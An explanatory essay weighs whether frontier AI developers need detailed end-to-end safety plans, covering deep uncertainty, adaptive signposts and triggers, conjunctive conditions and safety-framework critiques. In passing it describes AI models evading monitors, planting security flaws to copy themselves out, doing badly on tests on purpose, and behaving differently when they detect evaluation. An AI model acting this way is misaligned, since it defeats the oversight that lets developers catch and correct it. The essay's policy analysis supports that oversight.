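# Detailed AI safety plans, false precision and adaptive planning under deep uncertainty

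## What the dispute is about

A few companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that would surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. Their critics say that none of them has a credible plan for doing so safely. Others, including some people inside the companies, reply that nobody yet knows enough about such systems to write a detailed plan, and that one written now would mislead its readers. Specialists in long-term public planning, who work on problems such as water supply in a changing climate, offer a third position. They write plans that set out in advance how the plans themselves will change. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about planning, and the parties often misunderstand each other because they use the word "plan" to mean different things.

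### The companies and their goal

In ordinary use, frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. The term gained a more precise legal meaning in September 2025, when California enacted a transparency law for such companies. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later adjustments. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The legal threshold is based on the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

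Several of these companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes this as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories want a ban on developing it, at least until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely. The dangers they list include loss of human control and human extinction. No such system exists yet, so any claim about how one would behave is an inference from weaker systems or from theory.

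### What the critics ask for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, made an early version of the request in 2022. OpenAI had just published its approach to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Rob Bensinger, writing on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, praised OpenAI for publishing, although both men disagreed with the approach. He then challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to write down their own plans and announce them as their current plans.

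Under the challenge, a plan could branch wherever the company expected to settle a crucial uncertainty later, and it could obscure sensitive parts. Bensinger did not expect events to follow the plan. He wanted one because writing a plan forces an organisation to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and, when one assumption changes, update everything that depends on it. He ruled out plans as vague as working out how to build the technology and then being especially conscientious.

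Yudkowsky, an outsider, had the impression at the time that the two companies had no plan, secret or otherwise. Developers have since published a great deal about safety, but the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still gave no company more than a C- for its work on existential risk. Whether the published material contains a plan depends on what counts as one.

### Forecasts, agendas, commitments and plans

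A forecast is a claim about what will happen, for example that AI will automate most AI research by 2030, perhaps with a probability attached. It may be right or wrong, but it doesn't commit its author to doing anything.

A research agenda sets out the problems that a group intends to work on and what it hopes to achieve. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), which collects evidence on how developers propose to handle the most serious risks, includes an example from Anthropic. The company aims for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to reach the point by 2027 where it "can reliably detect most model problems". In the long run, it hopes for something like a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or to seek power. The goal has a date and a rough standard of success. On its own, it doesn't specify what Anthropic would do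 with its models if interpretability fell short of that standard in 2027, which a plan would have to include.

If-then commitments come closer. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated level of ability (a capability threshold), stated safeguards will be in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, traces the practice to September 2023, when companies began to publish such policies voluntarily. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later; METR counts twelve that have published one. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a similar document, a "frontier AI framework", describing how they set thresholds, assess their models against them and respond. A company can comply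 without writing anything about superintelligence, because its thresholds may cover only abilities that its staff can already describe.

An end-to-end plan sets out what the developer intends to do at every stage from today's systems to superintelligence, why it expects those actions to be enough, and what it will do if they aren't. Such a plan would take its timing from forecasts, its methods from research agendas and some of its decision points from if-then commitments. The critics complain that nobody has joined these pieces together, so a research agenda alone, however good, does not address their complaint.

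### Risk and deep uncertainty

The case against detailed plans rests on how little anyone knows, so the kind of ignorance matters. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction, which depends on where a probability comes from. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is one in six, and anyone can work this out from the die's symmetry without throwing it. A house's chance of burning can't be worked out that way, but an insurer can estimate it from records. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 similar houses, each has a 1% chance of burning in a given year, and the fires are independent. The insurer should expect 100 fires, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the number will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 19 years out of 20. The insurer can predict the total fairly closely without knowing which houses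 will burn.

Knight's remaining category is the estimate, where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can calculate and reach a judgment, but has no set of sufficiently similar decisions that would show how often such judgments fail. Knight reserved the word "risk" for measurable cases and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones, which arise mostly because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The first AI system able to outthink its overseers would belong in this category because there would be no earlier systems of that kind to compare it with.

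He added that the difference is one of degree, because nothing is wholly unique and any case can be grouped with others if the standard of similarity is loose enough. The difference is also one of degree in AI. A developer can measure how often its current model complies with malicious requests, much as an insurer counts fires. It has no comparable record of how often safety methods that work on today's models keep working on models far more capable than their overseers. A single plan would have to include both kinds of knowledge.

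People can put a number on anything, and Knight accepted that someone who faces a single case turns an opinion into odds and acts on them as on any other odds. But he insisted that this person makes two judgments, the estimate itself and how much to trust it. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of disaster at 20%, one after studying a thousand similar cases and the other on a hunch. If the only choice is whether to take a bet today, their advice supports the same decision. If it is also possible to wait, test or keep a fallback, there is a much stronger reason to do so when the estimate is a hunch, because new evidence could change it a lot.

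The modern literature widens Knight's idea. Standard decision theory, as the philosopher Casey Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, explains, starts from a table. The rows are the available actions, the columns are the ways the world might turn out, and each cell holds the consequence of taking that action in that world. At a roulette wheel the rows are bets and the columns are the slots where the ball can land. Given a probability p(s) for each state s, and a value u for each consequence c(a, s), the rational choice is the action a with the highest expected value:

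EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(c(a, s)), summed over all the states s.

The DMDU Society, a professional association for decision-making under deep uncertainty, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities to place on the model's inputs, or which consequences matter and how much. These correspond to c, p and u in the formula. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the American research institute that did much to develop the field, uses nearly the same definition and warns that people who ignore deep uncertainty risk overconfidence and policies "brittle to surprise".

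Knight was concerned only with p. The wider definition also covers ignorance about how the system works and conflict over what matters, and it counts disagreement as well as ignorance. Two experts who are certain of opposite things therefore leave a government in deep uncertainty, even though neither expert is uncertain. Helgeson adds that the formula requires a complete table of every action worth considering and every contingency that matters. With a new technology, drawing up that table may be the hardest part of the work.

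Deep uncertainty falls short of total ignorance. Jan Kwakkel, a policy analyst at Delft University of Technology, notes in the DMDU Society's *Managing deep uncertainty* (2017) that people facing it can usually list plausible futures even when they cannot rank them by likelihood. Planning methods for deep uncertainty start from such a list.

### Detail, confidence and commitment

A plan sets out what its authors will do to reach a goal, and under what circumstances. Arguments over whether developers should have one tend to merge three properties that can vary separately. Detail is how much the plan specifies, including steps, dates, quantities and who is responsible. Confidence is how likely its authors say it is to work. Commitment is how hard they have made it for themselves to depart from it.

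A plan's detail, the confidence behind it and the commitment it makes can vary separately. For example, three leaders might plan a party's walk across a mountain pass next month in different ways. The first writes three pages of timings, turnings and rest stops, but notes at the top that the weather is unpredictable and the party may change any of it. This plan has detail only. The second says the party will certainly get across, but names no route and promises nothing, so this plan has confidence and little else. The third has no route and won't estimate the odds, but has sworn to the walkers' families that the party will turn back if it hasn't reached the top by two o'clock. This plan has commitment, with only enough detail to specify the promise.

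The documents on AI also treat detail, confidence and commitment separately. Bensinger asked for a good deal of detail, disclaimed confidence, and demanded little commitment, since a company could revise its "current" plan as it learned. The California statute mostly concerns commitment. A large developer must comply with its published framework and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. It may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute therefore does bind developers, but loosely, and equally so whether their frameworks are vague or precise.

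### Three views and four questions

The first view is that a developer intending to build superintelligence has a duty to publish a plan for getting all the way there, detailed enough for outsiders to find its faults. People who hold this view accept that much of the plan will turn out to be wrong, but they think mistakes do little harm while they are still on paper. They also suspect that a developer that can't write down its plan doesn't have one.

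The second view is that nobody knows enough yet to write a detailed end-to-end plan. The systems do not exist, and the methods for making them safe will depend on discoveries nobody has made, so the later parts of the plan would be made up. Including them would produce false precision, meaning statements that are more exact than the evidence supports and that readers and authors then trust too much. On this view, it is better to look a limited distance ahead, deal with the problems that can be foreseen, and repeat, as Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has argued in an online exchange with critics.

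People who hold the third view accept the second view's account of what people know but reject its conclusion. They think deep uncertainty is a reason to plan differently. Kwakkel writes that planners design an adaptive plan from the outset to be altered, so that changes are prepared rather than improvised. They decide what to do now and choose signposts, which are things to monitor because they show whether the plan's assumptions still hold. For each signpost they set a trigger, the value at which a prepared action must start. For instance, a developer might decide that if a model evades its monitors in more than one test run in a thousand, staff will stop using it for research until they have found out why. An adaptive plan is close to the branching plan that Bensinger was willing to accept. It can be very specific about the next year and only rough about the fifth, and it doesn't require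 planners to forecast which branch events will take.

The three views disagree on four questions, and evidence bears on each. One is whether a more detailed plan makes people overconfident or exposes the weak steps. Another is whether having a plan makes it harder to change course. The second view is stronger if people stick to a written plan after the facts no longer support it, and weaker if people without a plan stick just as firmly to what they were already doing.

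Even supporters of adaptive planning disagree on the third question, whether triggers should bind. If the people who set a trigger can waive it, they may do so when it matters most, because responding will usually be expensive and there will be arguments for carrying on. But a binding trigger may force an expensive response to a badly chosen measurement, or hold back one company while its competitors go ahead.

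The last question is whether warning will come in time. An adaptive plan helps only if, once a signpost reaches its trigger, the response can take effect by the time the harm would otherwise arrive. A water authority watching a river over decades can often meet that condition. An AI developer may not be able to if AI abilities grow quickly, or if a model behaves well under test and badly afterwards. The developer would then have to act before any signpost changed.

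## The view that detailed plans would mislead

Rohin Shah heads the work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) A critic asked him online whether he had a plan for superintelligence that didn't share its makers' aims. Shah replied that he didn't think it made sense to "have a plan" in the way his critics mean. If he had one, it might be his cycle of forecasting problems and addressing them. He thought the company's present lines of defence could scale up to superintelligence, but he expected surprises, and expected some of the important work to concern things he hadn't thought of.

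### How far ahead to look

Shah explained the approach at greater length to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI risk, in an interview recorded in December 2025 and published the following June. He was giving his own opinions, not Google's. His team asks what could go wrong over a coming period, usually three months to five years depending on the subject, given the abilities it expects models to have. It then checks whether the company is ready. If not, the company might slow down, pause development or go to governments. Shah called it "sheer hubris" to claim a plan for solving every problem superintelligence might bring, since nobody has identified all the problems.

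His example came from anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. The rational answer to some of these questions depends on who is asking, so an AI with exactly its makers' values could still reach different beliefs. People might then be unwise to delegate such questions even to a perfectly aligned AI. Shah thinks this could matter before superintelligence, and he doesn't want to have to find and solve every such puzzle today.

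He also gave a more practical example, about training data. Two or three years before the interview, many people wanted developers to add more writing about alignment to the data, so that models would be better at helping with alignment research. By the time he spoke, opinion had largely reversed and researchers wanted to filter such writing out. A detailed plan based on the earlier advice could well have made the models more dangerous.

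Five years covers many generations of models, and Shah objected when his interviewer made it sound shorter than it is. For instance, his team relies on reading the reasoning models write out before they answer, and his median guess was that this would stay useful for about four years. The team was already considering what to use afterwards.

Planning in stretches works only if each stretch is similar enough to the last for earlier lessons to apply. Shah's team therefore assumes that AI progress is roughly continuous, meaning that it rises smoothly with the computing power and labour that go into it. Progress can be continuous in this sense and still speed up sharply over time. If AI systems take over much of the research, the labour going into AI could double in months instead of years, leaving less time for each round of forecasting and fixing. In a reply posted under the commentary *On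 Google's Safety Plan*, someone who appears to have helped write the company's safety paper conceded that continuous progress can be very fast, and that the team could be wrong about whether progress will jump.

OpenAI rests its approach on the same assumption. It writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when toy systems would become world-changing ones. A developer could then only practise for that moment and treat its current models with exaggerated caution, so OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the present one. It therefore releases models, studies how people use and misuse them, and revises its safeguards. It rejects "working backward from hypothetical end states", which is roughly the approach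 critics want developers to take. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

A five-year horizon leaves out superintelligence only if superintelligence is more than five years away. Shah thought it might take a decade for AI to match human AI researchers. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster progress. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him telling a Toronto audience that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". If Christiano is right, Shah's team would have to plan for that danger now under Shah's own method, so part of the disagreement over plans is about timelines.

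### Whether successful projects had plans

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that a world on course to survive would already have a written plan. In a well-known response, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) doubted that surviving worlds have such a plan, and that Yudkowsky had an accurate picture of what successful plans look like.

The remark stems from a disagreement about trial and error. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that could be fatal. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can build small models of the ways alignment fails, and they can test interpretability methods against standards that those methods don't yet meet. Christiano adds that success may come by any of several routes.

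In the discussion under the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered the Wright brothers as a counterexample. He argued that their plan for solving flight worked even though it would not have counted as a plan by Yudkowsky's standards. Christiano called this closely related to his own point.

The comparison is a good one, though it supports both sides. The Wright brothers had to discard the published tables of aerodynamic data and take their own measurements in a wind tunnel they built, so a detailed design based on those tables would have been wrong. But they also knew that Otto Lilienthal, an experienced glider pilot, had lost control, fallen and broken his neck. They decided that control was the key problem and learned most of what they needed before building a powered aeroplane. They knew little about the details of the finished machine, but they had identified the problem most likely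 to kill them and worked on it first in conditions they could survive.

Another participant in that discussion answered that Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the general value of trial and error, but claims it will be unavailable for the one attempt that matters. Shah accepts a version of this. He wrote that methods developed on AIs that can't take over must at some point work on AIs that can. He thinks this step is much smaller than the distance from Google's Gemini 3 model to superintelligence, because by then researchers will have worked with systems that are almost able to take over. Geoffrey Irving, founder of the research non-profit Resolution, is less sure that the step will be small. In a podcast episode recorded in June 2026, he told the host, Reed, that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence.

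One of Shah's critics offered ten-to-one odds that projects such as Apollo and the Manhattan Project had, quite early, a high-level roadmap of things to try against their core problems, even if many details later changed. Shah replied that by this standard Google DeepMind also has a plan, in its safety paper of more than 100 pages, but that people in AI safety debates usually mean something quite different by "plan". In his experience, detailed roadmaps suit projects of up to about ten person-years but fail to describe how large, important projects go. He also noted that people seldom advise start-up founders, who face similar novelty, to write detailed roadmaps.

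If a roadmap of things to try is enough, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, but they still differ on how far it should reach. Google DeepMind's paper left goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence for future work. Shah recalled that "novel risks from superintelligence" meant risks other than misalignment, and he believes some of the paper's methods could go a long way.

Christiano doesn't think a plan is what separates worlds that survive from worlds that don't, but he concedes some points to the critics. He writes that people usually solve technical problems by being confronted with their failures, but that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time, so they will need to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. He also writes that if the problem is severe and arrives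 quickly, it would be much better to start with a clearer plan that looked workable on paper, even though people would still have to adapt it.

### Older forms of the argument

Economists and political scientists made similar arguments long before AI. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described two ways of making policy. In the first, the textbook method, officials settled their values, listed every option, traced all the consequences and chose the best. Lindblom thought this was impossible for any complicated problem because no one had the information or brainpower to do it. In the second, competent officials compared a few options that differed slightly from current policy, tried one, and expected to return to the problem. They learned from past steps what similar steps would do. No step required predictions beyond anyone's knowledge,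 and officials could often correct a mistake quickly. Shah's method resembles this second one but involves more forecasting.

Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, replied in 1964 that muddling through is adequate only when current policies already give mostly satisfactory results and when the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same in nature. A city adjusting its bus routes meets those conditions. Shah assumes that the problems AI poses will also stay much the same in nature, but Irving doubts it.

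Friedrich Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), criticised economists who tried to steer economies as engineers steer machines. He argued that in a system with very many interacting parts, science can often predict the general pattern of events but not particular events, because nobody can gather all the facts that determine them. He preferred true but imperfect knowledge to "a pretence of exact knowledge that is likely to be false". He also faulted economists for treating what they could measure as what mattered. That criticism applies as much to a developer that judges its safety mainly by test scores as to one with a ten-year timetable.

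The closest precursor to the complaint about false precision is the work of the economist Charles Manski, who began writing about "incredible certitude" in policy analysis in 2011. One of his main examples was the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost. In 2010 it forecast that the health-care reform then before Congress would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The law was hundreds of pages long and would change the behaviour of millions of people and firms, yet the headline estimate was a single figure with no range. Manski thought that analysts reach such figures by making assumptions too strong to believe, and that readers then forget the assumptions. He wanted the office to keep forecasting, but to publish ranges and show how its conclusions depended on its assumptions. A safety plan could likewise give dates as ranges and state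 the assumption that supports each step.

### Eight conditions

There is also an argument from probability. A plan that needs many things to be true is less likely to succeed than any one of them is to be true, and people tend to underestimate by how much, an error that psychologists have studied in experiments. Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, applied the argument to Google's safety plan of April 2025, which he considered the best from any frontier developer. He listed eight conditions that it needs, and thought there were more:

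1. AI abilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Google, or somebody, can tell accurately what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous abilities if a model has them.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or people can supervise it well enough that its alignment doesn't matter.
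6. Google will spend enough of its computing power on alignment when more profitable uses are available.
7. An AI capable enough to solve alignment is not yet capable enough to threaten human survival.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

Dickens gives no probabilities for the eight conditions, but if they are independent and each is 90% likely, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If each is 80% likely, the chance falls to 17%. For the plan to be 90% likely to succeed, each condition would have to be nearly 99% likely.

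The result depends heavily on whether the conditions are independent. If the eight conditions at 90% either all held or all failed, the chance that all held would be 90%. If no two ever failed together, their 10% chances of failure would add up to 80%, leaving only a 20% chance that all held. The real conditions are probably linked. For example, a sudden jump in ability would also shorten the time for working out safeguards. The calculation can't establish how safe Google's plan is, but it shows that a list of individually plausible conditions is poor grounds for confidence.

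Shah would dispute conditions 5 to 8, which come from Dickens's reading that the plan requires AI to do the alignment research. Shah rejects that description of Google DeepMind's approach. He compares using AI for research to hiring staff, which increases output and carries the risk of bad hires but is not a safety plan. With only the first four conditions, the illustrative figures rise to 66% and 41%. Shah's answer is weaker for a period of very fast progress, because he too would expect AI systems to speed up safety research enough to keep pace.

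Dickens's remedy is breadth. He calls a plan "depth-first" if it follows one path, and "breadth-first" if it combines actions that depend on different conditions, so that some still work when others fail. Suppose a developer had three independent routes to safety, each with a 43% chance. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.43)³ ≈ 0.81.

If three independent routes each have a 17% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 43%, so breadth can offset considerable doubt about each route. This matters in practice because, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano now thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

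The gain shrinks when routes depend on the same conditions. If three routes each need eight conditions at 90%, and all three share one of them, such as the absence of sudden jumps, the chance that at least one route works falls to 77%. With four shared conditions it is 63%, and with all eight shared the three routes are effectively one and the chance is 43% again. Google's plan has some breadth, since the company tries to train models that don't pursue the wrong aims and also restricts and monitors them in case the training fails. But both defences may depend on staff recognising in time what a model can do. Irving told Reed that the leading companies have broadly similar plans, which could work, though nobody has a strong argument that they will. Several companies following similar plans provide much less protection than the same number of independent attempts.

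### Detail or a single path

The conjunction argument is usually made against detailed plans, but Dickens used it against an approach mostly like Shah's. Anyone who forecasts and iterates needs his first four conditions, which amount to change gradual enough to foresee, time to respond, and measurements that reveal danger. Leaving these conditions out of a plan doesn't make them more likely to hold. If Google's document omitted every sentence about the pace of progress, a sudden jump would hurt the company just as badly, and outsiders would find it harder to notice that the company was counting on no such jump.

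Some kinds of detail do make a plan less likely to succeed. If a developer writes that its models will reach a certain ability in 2028 and that a certain monitoring method will then contain them, the plan depends on both predictions coming true. The developer might instead write that if the ability appears before the method has passed its tests, staff will stop using the model for research. This version is at least as detailed, but it covers a case that would have ruined the first. The argument is therefore a reason to avoid relying on a single path or treating a forecast as settled, but not a reason to avoid writing down alternatives. Dickens wants companies to publish what they'll do if a step in their main plan fails, and governments to require plans for different speeds of progress.

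Shah's position still has some merit despite this. Alternatives multiply quickly, and most of those written for 2032 will concern problems that never arise or methods that nobody uses. Dickens partly agrees: he thinks the earliest branches matter most and doesn't recommend adding many layers. Planning also takes time from people who could be doing research. Shah complained to 80,000 Hours that outsiders often ask companies for displays of concern about safety that take staff away from making models safer. That is a good reason to keep the distant part of a plan short, but a developer should still name the assumptions on which its work for the next two years depends, since its staff have to make them anyway.

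### What would count as failure

Anyone who forecasts and iterates also needs to know when the method has stopped working. Shah named several things that would change his mind or his company's course. The first is faster progress. Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combined many tests of ability into a single score. When Shah spoke, the scores of successive models had risen in roughly a straight line since 2020, and he wanted to watch for an upward bend. The second is catching a model planting a security flaw so that it could copy itself out of the company. The third is finding that the company is unprepared for a problem it expects within the planning horizon.

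In adaptive planning terms, these are signposts, but none has a trigger. Shah didn't say how sharp the bend would have to be, or how unprepared the company would have to be before it paused, and he said only that it would "possibly" pause. He was wary of the word "committing" even for measures he supports, because he expects the best course to change as research advances.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the complaint that the bar for calling a model dangerous seems to rise whenever the models improve. Shah answered that developers learn what to test for as abilities appear. He said that between two versions of Gemini, his colleagues had substantially improved their analysis of how a model might help someone make weapons of mass destruction and made the tests more rigorous. He conceded that such learning is "not that easily distinguishable" from moving the goalposts. An outsider could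 tell the two apart more easily if the company had written down beforehand what result would worry it, and then explained any change.

Good results can't settle the matter either. Wiblin's summary of the interview includes Shah's view that success at aligning current models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones. The feedback may also be getting worse. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want. Lindblom's officials could correct their mistakes because they could see them. But a developer whose models behave well mainly when tested might go through many rounds of forecasting and fixing, find fewer problems each time, and wrongly conclude that the method was working.

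## The view that a written, detailed plan is needed

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay of more than forty points on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that a world that survives would have had a written plan for survival decades before this stage, and would not have kept it secret. He saw no such plan. He said he could immediately point to holes in every candidate plan, and that the people proposing them seemed to think finding the holes was somebody else's job.

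The claim rests on an argument about when trial and error works. It can't be generalised from past cases, because nobody has observed whether a world survives superintelligence.

### Where trial and error stops

Engineers learn a great deal from failures such as bridge collapses, which they investigate so that the next design is better. Yudkowsky argues that with AI there will be a first time that people run a system able to kill them all if its aims are wrong. Every system they tested earlier will have been weaker, or in no position to succeed if it rebelled, so the test results will come from different conditions. If the safety method fails under the new conditions, nobody will be left to improve it. Developers must therefore use reasoning to find faults that would ordinarily show up in failures. Outsiders can't check reasoning that developers keep to themselves, and developers who have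 staked a company on it are badly placed to check it. This is why advocates of a detailed plan demand that it be written down and made public.

How much this proves depends on how different the new conditions are, and Christiano and Shah both think researchers will learn more from experiments on weaker systems than Yudkowsky expects. But someone who thinks the final step will be small still relies on an argument about a step nobody has taken, and writing that argument down takes little effort. The case for publishing it is somewhat weaker than the case for writing it, since a company could in principle pay hostile reviewers to attack a confidential plan.

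When Rob Bensinger challenged Anthropic and DeepMind later in 2022, he accepted two reasons for keeping some steps of a plan abstract. A sound but strange idea may put readers off permanently if a public document can't explain it fully, and a plan that draws on its authors' private understanding of AI might help others build more capable systems. He also hoped that companies would compete to have the most sensible plan. One reader in the discussion doubted that the companies had done very little strategic thinking, but added that if they had done so little, they might answer that they were "focused on identifying and tackling near-term problems". Shah defended a similar focus three years later.

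### What detail exposes

Suppose a developer says that its staff will review anything suspicious its AI agents do. Nobody can find fault with that, because it could describe almost any arrangement. Now suppose the developer adds that it will run 10,000 agents, that each will take 1,000 actions a day, that an automatic monitor will flag one action in a thousand, and that a reviewer can examine 200 flagged actions a day. The agents will take ten million actions a day and the monitor will flag 10,000 of them, so the developer will need 50 reviewers every day. If it has budgeted for five, it can discover the shortfall from the written plan, before any harm is done. The figures may all turn out to be wrong, but the calculation still shows which quantities matter and what would have to change if the number of agents doubled.

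This kind of checking can find contradictions and missing steps, but it can't reveal a danger that neither the plan's writers nor its readers have thought of. A consistent plan can also rest on a false belief about how AI systems work. Still, Michael Dickens was able to list eight conditions that Google's safety plan needed, and he could do so only because Google had published enough for him to work from.

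### Whether a sparse document can mislead

Publishing little may not protect a company from the charge of false precision. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argued in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that leaving things out also conveys confidence. They reviewed published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a draft from xAI. Their piece was part of a MIRI series, but they were speaking for themselves and not for the institute.

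The reviewers compared frontier development to crossing a minefield. The people crossing must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on those they can't yet detect. The companies did best at the first task and, in the reviewers' judgment, almost entirely neglected the third. A developer that lists some dangers, sets a threshold for each and then carries on is assuming, even if it never says so, that everything off the list is too unlikely or too mild to matter.

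Part of the critique adds qualifications that the companies left out. Google DeepMind had described its safeguards for models that "pose" risks of severe harm, but it could only mean models that its staff assess to pose them. These can differ because a test shows only the minimum a model can do. Users may later draw out more, and a model may deliberately do badly when tested. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the company never applies the safeguards meant for it.

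The reviewers' best example was Anthropic's policy, in which the company promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat model, or route to harm, that carried substantial risk. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of the policy's commitments, saying the ability was not yet well enough understood. Collman and colleagues replied that evidence of low risk, rather than poor understanding, would justify leaving persuasion out. They were right, and they could catch the inconsistency because Anthropic had written down both the promise and its reason for the exclusion. A company that had never mentioned persuasion would have avoided this criticism, so every company has some reason to write less.

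Their general charge is harder to support. A company that is silent about a danger may have nothing useful to say. Their remedy also brings back the problem of false precision, because they want developers to estimate the total risk, including risk from dangers nobody has foreseen, "even if that number is itself a guess". They cite NASA as an organisation that publishes such numbers, but its record only partly supports them. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster. The managers' number misled people more than silence would have, but the gap between the two estimates was a warning, which Feynman could see because both groups had given figures.

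All five companies have since revised their frameworks, so the criticisms of particular sentences may no longer apply.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has made the most systematic attempt to judge whether developers have credible plans. The fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades by domain, using a fixed description of each grade. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the Institute averaged their grades.

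Existential safety was the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade for it on the Institute's scorecard, a D+, although the Institute writes in its summary that no company exceeds a C-. Google DeepMind received a D and the other six companies an F. The domain also covers monitoring of models inside the company, safety research and support for outside researchers. The reviewers placed the three leaders above the rest because of their research, but still found that the three had "no explicit safety strategy". The Institute's staff found no public document from any of the nine companies with numerical bounds on the risk of losing control.

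The previous edition, from December 2025, gave similar results. The Independent reported that no company had scored above a D for existential risk, and the Future of Life Institute found that the same three companies lacked an explicit strategy. The rise from D to D+ means little because the panel gained a member between editions and each reviewer chose the weights.

The grades are good evidence that no company has published a plan that satisfies these reviewers, but weaker evidence that no plan exists. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor strategy, and the Chinese developer Z.ai told the Institute that it has an unreleased internal strategy. The Institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and some of its reviewers are well-known critics of the industry.

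The standard is also open to question. Under the Institute's definition, a company would ideally have detailed agendas "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. This requires both detail and confidence, so a developer that published a thorough plan and honestly put its chance of success at one in three would fall short, even though it would have done what Bensinger asked. The definition also includes things any developer could supply now, including clear criteria for halting development and a protocol for handling serious signs of misalignment. The evidence lists Google DeepMind's safety paper as a research agenda, so the company's low grade partly reflects the disagreement over what to call a plan.

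### Plan A

The most detailed published plan for reaching superintelligence comes from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, rather than a developer. *AI 2040*, which the group released in July 2026, has six authors and presents its proposal, Plan A, as a story with dates. More than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as verification, economics and hidden AI projects.

In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies publish all their AI research. Each government can also destroy the other's computing capacity if the deal collapses, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. In the early 2030s the two countries together raise a shared limit on AI ability. Around the middle of the decade they hold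 it at the level of the most gifted humans and put very large numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment, in data centres built to contain them even if their aims are wrong. Superintelligence follows in 2040, rather than in 2030, its estimated date without the deal.

The plan has several stated assumptions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that it stipulates that the United States chooses wisely, but has every other country pursue its own interests and cheat when that benefits it. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a government secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead, which gives the deal a time limit. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan without expecting governments to adopt it, but does mean to predict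 what would happen if they did.

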